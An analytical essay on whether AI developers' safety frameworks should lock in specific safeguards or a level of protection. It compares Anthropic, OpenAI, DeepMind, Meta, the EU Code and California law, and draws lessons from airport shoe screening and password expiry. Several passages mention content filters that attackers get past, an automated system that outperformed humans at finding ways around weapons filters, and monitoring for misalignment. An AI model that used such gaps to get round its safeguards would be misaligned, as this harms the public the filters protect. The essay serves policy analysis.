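# Locking in a level of protection or locking in specific measures: two non-regression rules for AI safety commitments

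## What does it mean to lock in a level of protection rather than a measure?

A non-regression rule allows a party to strengthen its commitments but not to weaken them. In AI safety, these are the commitments that developers of the most capable models publish in safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from those models. A company that promises never to weaken its framework may mean that it will keep its current safeguards, or that it will maintain the level of protection they give, by whatever method. These promises require different things once the model or the people trying to misuse it change, because the same safeguards may no longer give the same protection.

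### Safety frameworks and the wish to hold them still

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

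Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. A typical one is the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, certain stronger protections must be in place before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls these conditional promises "if-then commitments". Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected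 systems without a person guiding each step.

A safeguard is a specific step a developer takes to reduce risk. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit how the model is used, such as content filters, which inspect users' requests or the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against misuse, though they require extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Because every safeguard lets some attacks through, developers layer several, so a non-regression rule usually has to cover a set of safeguards.

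The company that writes a framework can also rewrite it. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, reasonably, since nobody knew in 2023 what the right safeguards for a 2026 model would be. Anthropic's policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, openly left some thresholds and safeguards to a later version. But the same freedom lets a company drop a promise as soon as keeping it becomes a burden. In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. A revision can tighten or loosen the rules, and the fact that one is happening doesn't show which. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which AI companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best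 on measures such as watermarking and worst on the security of model weights.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays criticisms of Anthropic by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of the company's framework abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list that included very aggressive filtering of biological content and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Calvin was objecting to the loss of a promise, while much of Amodei's answer described protective steps the company had taken. Someone could accept every item on both lists and still not know whether Anthropic had regressed, because that depends on whether the company should have to preserve the promise or the protection.

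### The two rules

Under a **measure-level rule**, every safeguard in the old set must also appear in the new set. In the notation of sets:

old safeguards ⊆ new safeguards

The developer may add to the set. It may not remove anything or swap one thing for another, however good the replacement.

Under an **outcome-level rule**, the protection that the new set gives must be at least the protection that the old set gave:

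P(new safeguards) ≥ P(old safeguards)

P is the level of protection. The developer may remove, replace or redesign safety measures, as long as P does not fall.

Regulators have long drawn this distinction. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), which summarises a workshop of American regulators and researchers, defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the measures to the regulated firm. A design standard specifies exactly how to comply. A regulator who writes a performance standard usually picks an absolute level, such as a limit on emissions, but a non-regression rule sets a level relative to the company's own past, its baseline. A company that starts out with poor protection is therefore required to provide only poor protection under either non-regression rule.

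The baseline for the measure-level rule is a list of measures, which is easy to write down, but the outcome-level rule needs a quantity that somebody estimated before the change. Companies may not have that estimate. Some participants at the workshop called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" because the performance of a required design may be unknown, and sometimes nobody has checked it.

It would be natural to think of the measure-level rule as simply the stricter of the two. If you keep everything you had, surely you keep the protection too? That holds only while the rest of the world stands still. Protection depends on the safeguards and also on the conditions they work in: how capable the model is, how many people attack it, how good they are at it. Once P takes both into account, the outcome-level rule splits into two versions. One compares the new safeguards with the old under the same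 present-day conditions:

P(new safeguards, conditions now) ≥ P(old safeguards, conditions now)

The other compares protection today with protection then:

P(new safeguards, conditions now) ≥ P(old safeguards, conditions then)

A developer that leaves its safeguards unchanged always passes the first test, because the two sides of the comparison are identical, but it can still fail the second.

### Three things that "outcome" can mean

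The two versions of the formula correspond to two things people mean by "protection", but neither covers a third meaning.

The narrowest way to define a level of protection is by safeguard performance, or how well a safeguard stops what it is meant to stop. For a filter, this could be the share of dangerous requests that it blocks. A level can also be defined by residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks commonly require an analysis of this risk, or a structured argument for safety, after safeguards are applied. Residual risk depends on safeguard performance, but also on how many people attempt misuse and how much harm each success can do. A third option is the range of threats that the safeguards address, which differs between frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI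 self-improvement, while Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

An invented example shows how the first two can differ. Suppose a developer runs a filter that lets through 4% of serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon. People make 1,000 such attempts in a year, so 40 succeed in getting a dangerous answer. The developer then releases a more capable model. Its help is more valuable, and as word spreads, the number of serious attempts rises to 3,000 a year. The developer can keep the old filter or replace it with one of two new ones.

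| Situation | Serious attempts a year | Share let through | Attempts that succeed | Measure-level rule | Outcome-level rule, read as performance | Outcome-level rule, read as residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: old model, old filter | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | – | – | – |
| New model, old filter kept | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | Met | Met | Broken |
| New model, first new filter | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | Broken | Met | Broken |
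| New model, second new filter | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | Broken | Met | Met |

Keeping the old filter satisfies the measure-level rule, but the number of people who get dangerous help triples from 40 the year before to 120. The first new filter is twice as good as the old one by any laboratory test, and under present conditions it halves that number to 60, which is still more than the year before. Only the second new filter brings the number below the previous year's level, to 30, but the measure-level rule forbids it because the old filter is no longer in place.

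To keep successes at 40 with 3,000 attempts, a filter can let through at most about 1.3% of them. If attempts multiply by some factor, the share that gets through has to shrink by the same factor. A developer whose models attract more attackers each year therefore has to improve its filter each year to keep successes from rising.

Reading "outcome" as performance may be fairer to the developer, which controls its filter but not how many people attack it. But the company chose to release the model that drew the extra 2,000 attempts. People outside the company also have little reason to care about the percentage for its own sake, because their risk of harm depends on the number of successful attacks. Residual risk is therefore closer to the purpose of a promise about catastrophe, although performance is closer to what a company can test.

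Even the count of successes only approximates residual risk. If the more capable model's help is twice as dangerous, the 30 successes in the last row do as much damage as 60 did before, so the second new filter also fails.

The range of threats covered can shrink even when total successes fall and performance improves. Suppose that five people a year also try to get help with a chemical weapon. The old filter caught nearly all of them, but the second new filter, which was trained only on biology, catches none. Total successes come to 35, still below the baseline of 40, and performance on biological requests is four times better. However, chemical weapons are no longer covered at all. A rule based only on the total or only on performance on biology would allow this change, while a rule that protects the range of threats covered would not.

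The obvious solution is to run the second new filter and keep the old one running too, which the measure-level rule allows. An attempt then has to get past both filters, and at most 30 of the biological attempts succeed. This is probably sensible for one filter, but each layer uses computing power and wrongly blocks some harmless requests. The computing overhead can be large. Constantin's report put it at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring. Under a strict measure-level rule, a developer would have to keep running every safeguard it had ever superseded.

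Regulators faced the same ambiguity long before AI. One participant at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe coined the term "trans-performance standards" for rules that target an ultimate objective, such as a river's water quality, rather than a narrower one, such as a plant's discharge limit. If more plants open, the water can get worse even though every plant stays within its limit. The old filter has the same problem when it faces 3,000 attempts.

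### From a stated goal to a named design

So far the two rules have looked like a choice between two boxes. Coglianese and Nash prefer to treat performance and design standards as the end points of a spectrum. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* likewise finds that regulators rarely adopt either approach in pure form and that hybrids are the norm. Promises about AI safeguards can be put on the same scale, and four points on it are worth telling apart. For the developer in the example they might read as follows:

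1. A stated goal: no more people will get help with a biological weapon from our models than did last year.
2. A required function: something will screen every request for help with biological weapons before the model answers.
3. A performance figure: the screening will let through no more than 4% of serious attempts.
4. A named design: the present filter, in its present version, will run on every request.

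A company that keeps the old filter while attempts triple breaks only the first promise. If it switches to the filter that lets through 1%, it breaks only the last. It keeps the second promise in both cases, and would keep it even with a filter that let through 90% of attempts. That promise specifies a function without a figure, so it sets no level of protection, and a company that locks in only functions has promised very little.

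Real commitments fall at various points along the line. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal, preserved in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), of having an internal method for finding ways around its filters that "matches or exceeds" what the outside participants in its reward programme could find. This goal is near the middle because it left the choice of method open. OpenAI's later proposal for common standards, described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, is nearer the goal end because developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, but could use different technical approaches.

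A standard expressed as a number can still restrict the methods used to meet it. Coglianese and Nash give the example of plants beside a railway track. A rule can require that the plants not become a fire hazard, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. Both are performance standards, but the second gives the railway much less choice. They also cite the observation that regulators sometimes write performance specifications that only one design of machine could meet. Similarly, if an AI company promises that its score on a particular test of filters will never fall, and the test suits only one kind of filter, the company has locked in that kind of filter.

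A single line also leaves out much of what frameworks contain. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one contributor to the problem or the whole problem. He calls a rule management-based if it commands a means directed at the whole problem. Many promises in safety frameworks look like this, such as promises to test every new model, bring in outside reviewers, or have a board oversee the policy. A measure-level rule is easy to apply to these promises, because the company either keeps the outside review or drops it. An outcome-level rule is harder to apply, because a review blocks no requests and so has no leak rate to compare. The review's value lies in the mistakes it leads the company to correct. Anyone who wants to replace it with something "equally protective" first has to say what it was protecting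 against and how well it did so.

### What an outsider has to check

Under a measure-level rule, an outside inspector checks that each item on last year's list is still in place. The inspector needs enough access to see that the filter runs on all the traffic, and needs to notice if a filter of the same name now blocks only the most blatant requests. Still, each question has a yes-or-no answer, and the inspector never has to judge whether the filter does any good. Inspectors tend to like this. Participants at the workshop reported that regulators found it especially hard to move from checklists of hardware to judging how effectively a facility performed.

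To check the effect of an outcome-level rule, an outsider must settle which of the three meanings applies and then find the before-and-after figures. Some figures are much easier to get than others. Coglianese and Nash contrast standards that rest on measurement, such as the continuous monitoring of a smokestack, with standards that rest on prediction, such as the computer simulation of a nuclear plant. Standards for rare catastrophes rest on prediction, because too few occur to measure. One participant feared that predictive models would encourage "legitimate self-delusion", where a firm interprets its own data in whatever way suits it.

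In the filter example, the developer can measure the 4% at least roughly, by paying skilled people to attack the filter and counting how often they get through. Statistical tests can then compare two filters. The 1,000 is much harder to measure, because the developer sees the attempts that the filter catches, but nobody has a list of those that slipped past, which matter most. So the reading of "outcome" that matters most to the public is also the one that an outsider is least able to verify. There are also few established ways to try. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, that no standardised external audits of compliance exist, and that policymakers have limited information about how effective different safeguards are.

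Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that rules of this kind can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He also notes that these rules differ in, among other things, who must prove compliance. With figures this uncertain, the result may depend on who has that burden. If the developer must show that the new filter protects as well as the old one and can't, the old filter stays in place, and the outcome-level rule starts to work like a measure-level rule. If the outsider must show that protection has fallen and can't, the change goes through.

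## Which of the two do developers' frameworks and the law lock in today?

Neither rule is fully in place today. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have not promised to keep every safeguard they run, and neither the European Union's code for AI developers nor California's AI safety act forbids a company from letting its protection fall. These texts fix procedure most firmly, such as who must approve a change and how soon the company must explain it. Anthropic's promise about its protections against chemical and biological weapons comes closest to locking in a level of protection. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework more openly than most, so its successive versions are a good place to start.

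### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was released in September 2023 and described methods in detail, including how much computing power testers should spend on drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 the company replaced much of this detail with broader standards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the new safeguard requirements as less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes, so that the company could adapt its safeguards as it learned more.

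Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that approach. Its central promise was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This promise sets an absolute level of protection, because it compares risk with what is acceptable rather than with last year's risk. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Level standards. Under the third, ASL-3, a system open to the general public had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as a hostile user would. For internal use and trusted customers, access controls combined with monitoring were enough.

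In October 2024 Anthropic also published specific measures it planned to use for ASL-3, which it described as non-binding. They included four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of what the filters let through, and a procedure for responding to newly found ways around them. The plans also listed many security controls, including decoy model weights that would reveal a thief. Anthropic could drop the decoys without breaking its commitment, provided that it still met the standard. It could also change the standard, as it did in May 2025 when it narrowed the security requirements to exclude more kinds of insider threat.

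Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February rewrite, no longer makes its central promise unconditionally. One column now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second column is more demanding, and the company will not commit to following it alone. Its reason is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

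Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this structure. According to Appendix B, Anthropic still uses the AI Safety Levels to describe the protections it maintains for existing models. For future capabilities, it no longer lists required controls, which it found "overly rigid", and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic training make a known type of biological weapon should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe with it.

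An argument is even less tied to particular safeguards than a performance standard is, because it leaves open both the method and the test. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that companies may disagree about what counts as a good assessment of risk.

### The promise to "maintain or improve"

For protections that already exist, the wording is firmer. In the column listing its own plans, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The protections it names are filters, access controls for trusted users whom it exempts from the filters, continual testing for ways around them, and security controls. The specifics may change, but the measures must remain at least as robust. This is an outcome-level rule with a short list of required functions. Anthropic could replace its filters with better ones, but it would have trouble claiming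 to have kept the promise if it ran no filters at all.

A non-regression rule needs a baseline, and Anthropic's documents set two. The policy requires filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which are Anthropic's filters against weapons requests. The Anthropic roadmap, a companion document of safety goals, promises protections "at least as rigorous as those we have in place today", in a passage dated 22 February 2026. If the filters improved between their first release and that date, the second baseline is higher. Neither baseline clearly rises when the filters improve again. If the company doubles the performance of its filters in 2027 and halves it in 2028, the filters may only be back at their 2026 level. Whether that breaks the promise depends on how one reads "maintain or improve".

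In the roadmap, Anthropic also undertakes to maintain the rigor of its protections, but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Its version of the outcome-level rule therefore promises that new safeguards will work at least as well as the old ones would under present conditions, but not that protection will stay as strong as it was before. The developer in the filter example who keeps the old filter would satisfy this rule, even though three times as many attempts succeed.

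Commentators disagree about how binding Anthropic's policy is. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists the ASL-3 promise among the policy's unilateral commitments. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the document is a plan of action and contains no commitments, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. The policy's text partly supports thezvi's view. According to a footnote, the column of company plans is an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents, and adds no new ones. The fuller version of the ASL-3 promise is in the roadmap, which Anthropic says is subject to change.

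Still, thezvi overstates the point a little. While the sentence remains in place, outsiders can catch Anthropic breaking it, which they couldn't do with a statement of good intentions. But Anthropic can remove the sentence, because the policy's amendment process lets it weaken a promise as easily as strengthen one. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose the change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance. Anthropic must then publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

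A second clause covers more than weapons. Anthropic publishes an assessment called a Risk Report every three to six months. When a report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. The company "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not "significantly increase the level of risk". This sentence is the closest the policy comes to a general outcome-level rule, but it requires only an attempt, exempts temporary changes, and allows any increase that is not significant. The clause also covers only changes in safeguards, so it does not apply if risk rises because the next model is more capable and the safeguards stay the same.

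### The roadmap promise and its record

The promise that sounds most like non-regression concerns goals. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It calls the goals public targets and "not hard commitments". The promise covers only one reason for lowering a goal, so a company that lowers one because its priorities have changed, or because it has concluded the goal was misguided, has still kept its promise.

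Anthropic logs every change to the roadmap, so there is a record to check the promise against. On 5 May 2026, the company moved one deadline from 15 May to 30 September. The task was to list what it would need to run its main work under extreme security, with estimates of cost and time. Anthropic said that staff were needed more for other security improvements. That reason concerns priorities, so the change doesn't break the promise. However, the company announced it ten days before the original deadline, and an outsider cannot tell whether the team would have met that deadline.

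The project ended similarly. Its goal had included physical security controls to match the simulated networks. In October Anthropic reported that it had built the prototypes and drawn up the inventory but "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls", in favour of other work. It considered the goal broadly achieved in substance, and its archive of past goals lists the project as completed. The same update added new goals for the physical security of data centres, so Anthropic may have had good reason to change the order of the work, but someone holding the company to its list would still count one item as missing.

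The most instructive entry concerns a goal that included a systematic review of a sample of Anthropic's training data, to check whether it agreed with the constitution, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The review caught nothing that existing reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also flagged nothing. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the whole goal, which had also included testing its arguments about alignment against deliberately misaligned models. It had done some of that testing, but less than it had intended.

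A measure-level rule would have forbidden Anthropic to drop the review, whereas under an outcome-level rule the decision would have depended on why the review found nothing. The existing reviews may catch everything worth catching, in which case dropping the new one does not reduce protection. Or the new review may have been bad at finding problems, and the company needed a better one. Planting faulty data and checking which reviews caught it would help to distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic's log has no record of such a test. The roadmap promise does not cover this case, since the company did not give inability as its reason.

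A developer can also remove a goal because it has met it. In October Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of equalling the outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways around its weapons filters. It had tested an automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of filter. The system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, and had needed one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks to months. Anthropic then took the goal off the roadmap, so its promise not to lower goals no longer covers that achievement.

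### When a threshold arrives

Events in November 2026 tested what the newer wording requires when a model becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company counts as met if, for example, it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the difference. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. METR had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It had found that the mid-July models posed low risk but thought it plausible that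 they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Version 2.2 made adequate safeguards a condition of training and deploying dangerous models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans at this threshold to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its internal AI development, systematically test its models' behaviour, and publish reports with outside review. It must delay its work only in certain competitive situations. If it clearly leads the field, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost its lead. If all its rivals at that level can make such an argument, it must match the protection they provide. The baseline in this second case is competitors' protection rather than Anthropic's own past level.

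Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary ones that it hopes "to formalize over time". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company was considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most capable models. For now, Anthropic's policy does not oblige it to repeat such a delay.

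### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) also locks in a level of protection but not specific measures. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the safeguards it lists are only examples. An internal advisory group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. The framework doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number or by comparison with past protection, so OpenAI could reduce its protection from ample to adequate without breaking the rule. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Constantin reported that the company was already revising the framework in August 2026, so the 2025 wording may not last.

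For theft of model weights, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels based on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale grades security by the strength of the attackers it should withstand, so the recommendation sets a level of protection without prescribing particular measures. For misuse, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body reviews it before general release.

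Meta's 2025 framework comes closest to locking in a level of residual risk. Meta will not release a model that would significantly help bring about one of the catastrophes the framework describes until mitigations have reduced the risk to a moderate level. But because this is an absolute ceiling, Meta's risk could rise from far below "moderate" to just inside it without breaking the commitment. Only a rule with a baseline would treat that rise as a step backwards.

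### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

In the Code's preamble, the signatories agree that more efficient alternatives to the Code's own methods deserve recognition if the developer can demonstrate equal or better safety or security results. This standard is based on outcomes, and the developer bears the burden of proof. However, it permits substitution without forbidding a decline in protection, and it does not use the developer's own earlier protection as the baseline.

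The Code's security appendix is more concrete. It pairs objectives, such as preventing unauthorised access to model weights, with specific measures for reaching them. The listed measures are defaults, which a signatory may replace with others that achieve the same objective. This links measures to outcomes more neatly than the other texts compared here do. But the appendix sets no numerical standard, so two security systems can both "prevent" unauthorised access in its sense and still fail at very different rates.

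The Code also requires signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance, and to keep their frameworks at the state of the art. The second duty sets a minimum level of protection that moves with good practice. A company that lags behind has to catch up, though one that was well ahead may be able to fall back to the general standard. Signatories must give their reasons for any framework update in a changelog and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within days.

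California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies almost wholly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The act sets no minimum level of protection and no standard that the justification must meet, so a developer may legally do what its framework once prohibited if it first weakens the framework and explains why.

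The law's effect also depends on which document the duty covers. Anthropic says in its policy that it handles California's definitions and thresholds in separate compliance frameworks. Nathan Calvin complains, in remarks relayed by thezvi, that the company wrote a weaker framework of this kind alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally. If the statutory duty to justify changes covers only the compliance document, Anthropic could weaken the "maintain or improve" promise in its main policy without having to explain the change to California. It would still have to log the change under its own rules, as long as it kept them.

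| Text | Named measures | Level of protection | Procedure for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Kinds of safeguard against chemical and biological weapons | At least as robust as before for those weapons; an attempt to avoid significant increases in risk elsewhere | Board approval, changelog |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Illustrative only | Severe risk "sufficiently" minimised | Internal review, decision by leadership |
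| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None fixed | Recommended security levels; acceptable remaining risk | Periodic review by the company |
| Meta, 2025 | None fixed | Risk no higher than moderate at release | Periodic review by the company |
| EU Code | Security measures, replaceable if the substitute meets the same objective | Acceptable risk; state-of-the-art framework | Changelog with reasons, copy to the AI Office |
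| California act | None | None | Publication and justification within 30 days |

The procedures in the right-hand column are the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see whether a changelog exists. But companies can loosen procedures too. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and its new policy extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the complete Risk Report, and set a minimum of 200 employees instead. It commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they made anyone safer.

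Amodei has proposed a law that would go further. According to the Associated Press, he wants to stop companies from training or releasing models above set levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Protection would then have to increase with the danger, which is roughly what the residual-risk reading requires. His own company declines to guarantee this in its policy.

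### What a reported risk level would allow

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. In July 2026 it rated overall alignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5. In September it rated misalignment risk "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which at face value is one step higher.

The two labels may not belong to the same scale. "Overall alignment risk" could be a total and "misalignment risk" one part of it, or they could be two names for the same thing. Version 3.4 of the policy, which was in force for both models, does not define a ranking of such words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August between the two cards, complicates the comparison further. It splits misalignment into several claims and applies "low" to the expected harm from one part, the misalignment already known. A reader therefore cannot tell from the change from "very low"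 to "low" whether Anthropic's protection fell.

None of the current rules required Anthropic to resolve this before release. The promise about weapons protections does not cover misalignment. The clause on significant increases in risk applies to changes in safeguards, so it did not cover any added risk that came from Opus 5.5 being more capable. California law would have required a justification only if Anthropic had changed its framework.

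Under an outcome-level rule, Anthropic would first have had to rate both models on the same scale. If the rule covered safeguard performance, the monitoring around Opus 5.5 would have had to catch at least as large a share of harmful actions as the monitoring around Opus 5. If the rule covered residual risk, Anthropic would have had to compare the chance of serious harm with July's and, if it was higher for any reason, add safeguards, restrict the model's use or hold it back. A measure-level rule would have required only that Anthropic keep every Opus 5 safeguard in place for Opus 5.5.

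Even with a shared scale of words, a rule that risk ratings must never rise would be loose. Suppose, with invented figures, that "very low" meant a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and "low" meant a chance between that and 1 in 1,000. A new model that raised the chance from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 9,000 would break the rule. The next model could then raise it to 1 in 1,100, about eight times as high, without breaking the rule.

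## How can locking in measures preserve safeguards that do not work?

Under a measure-level rule, Anthropic would not have had to define "low", but such a rule protects useless safeguards as firmly as useful ones. Organisations tend to keep useless safeguards even without a promise to do so, and a promise makes those safeguards harder to remove.

### Why useless safeguards survive

The process usually starts with a new danger, when someone has to act before anyone has measured what works. It is reasonable at that point to base the first safeguard on a plausible story about how it would stop an attack, but better evidence may never arrive because the harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year without a working safeguard and a 1% chance with one. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 82% if the safeguard does nothing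 and about 90% if it halves the risk. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore only 1.1 times as likely with a working safeguard, which is too small a difference to show whether the safeguard works.

Inspectors record that a safeguard is running because that is much easier to check than whether it works. After several years of clean inspections, people can easily mistake the record of compliance for evidence that the safeguard works.

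By then, a manager who removes the safeguard takes a personal risk for savings that go to the organisation. If the safeguard in the example does nothing, the chance of a catastrophe over the next five years is about 10% whether it stays or goes. A manager who keeps it will never have to defend that choice, but one who removes it has about a 10% chance of having to explain the decision to an inquiry. The manager will then find it as hard to prove that the safeguard was useless as its supporters found it to prove that it worked.

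Staff also have to spend time maintaining the safeguard, documenting it and preparing it for inspection. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, writes in his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that when the people who implement a requirement think it unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its exact wording and neglect its purpose.

A measure-level rule adds to this by defining compliance as keeping the safeguard in place, so removing it breaks the commitment. A manager has to keep the safeguard even with good evidence that it does nothing, because the rule makes no exception for such evidence.

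In his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), the security expert Bruce Schneier gave the name **security theater** to measures that make people feel safer but do little or nothing to make them safer. He thinks such measures are sometimes worthwhile, and in a 2007 essay he defended the electronic tags that hospitals put on newborn babies. Strangers very rarely abduct babies from hospitals, but many parents fear it, and a cheap tag brings their fear closer to the real risk. In AI, safety theater is a visible safeguard that reassures people but reduces risk little or not at all. Schneier's defence is weaker there, because nobody has shown that the danger is small, and a reassured public may stop asking for safeguards that work.

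### Shoes and passwords

On 22 December 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. American airport screeners began asking some passengers to take their shoes off, and in August 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made it compulsory for nearly everyone. The rule lasted almost 19 years. When Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it in July 2025, she credited better screening technology and the other layers of airport security.

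The public evidence doesn't quite prove critics' long-standing charge that the rule was security theater. Nobody has brought down an airliner with a shoe bomb since Reid's attempt, but such attacks are so rare that we can infer little about the rule from their absence. From 2011 the TSA let young children and members of its PreCheck programme keep their shoes on, but it chose those passengers because it thought them less dangerous, so the exemption wasn't a natural experiment. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, so they don't isolate the effect of removing shoes, but they do show that screeners can carry out a long list of visible procedures and still miss nearly all the threats they are meant to catch.

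The shoe rule may have been useful in 2006 and unnecessary by 2025, if the new equipment is as good as Noem claimed. A measure-level rule would have kept it whether or not it was still useful.

The evidence on passwords is much better. For decades, many organisations made users change their passwords every few months, so that a thief who had stolen one would lose access at the next change. This works only if the thief cannot guess the new password from the old one.

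In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this assumption in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. They cracked about 60% of the passwords, which gave them 7,752 accounts with at least one known password that the user had later replaced. They then wrote software to try the small changes people tend to make, such as raising a number at the end by one. For 17% of these accounts, the software found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. An attacker who had also stolen the file of scrambled passwords could test guesses at full computer speed, and would have broken 41% of the accounts within three seconds each.

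These figures come from one university and from accounts with at least one password that the researchers could crack, so they probably overstate the problem for people who choose strong passwords. Even in this sample, a forced change would have stopped or at least delayed the thief on many accounts. But NIST, the US standards body, says in its FAQ that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them. Forced changes may therefore help some users after a theft while making the first theft easier.

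In 2017, seven years after the study, NIST advised that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes, which discouraged the practice without prohibiting it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibited it, stating that organisations that check passwords "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". Organisations must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password, which serves the original purpose of locking out a thief.

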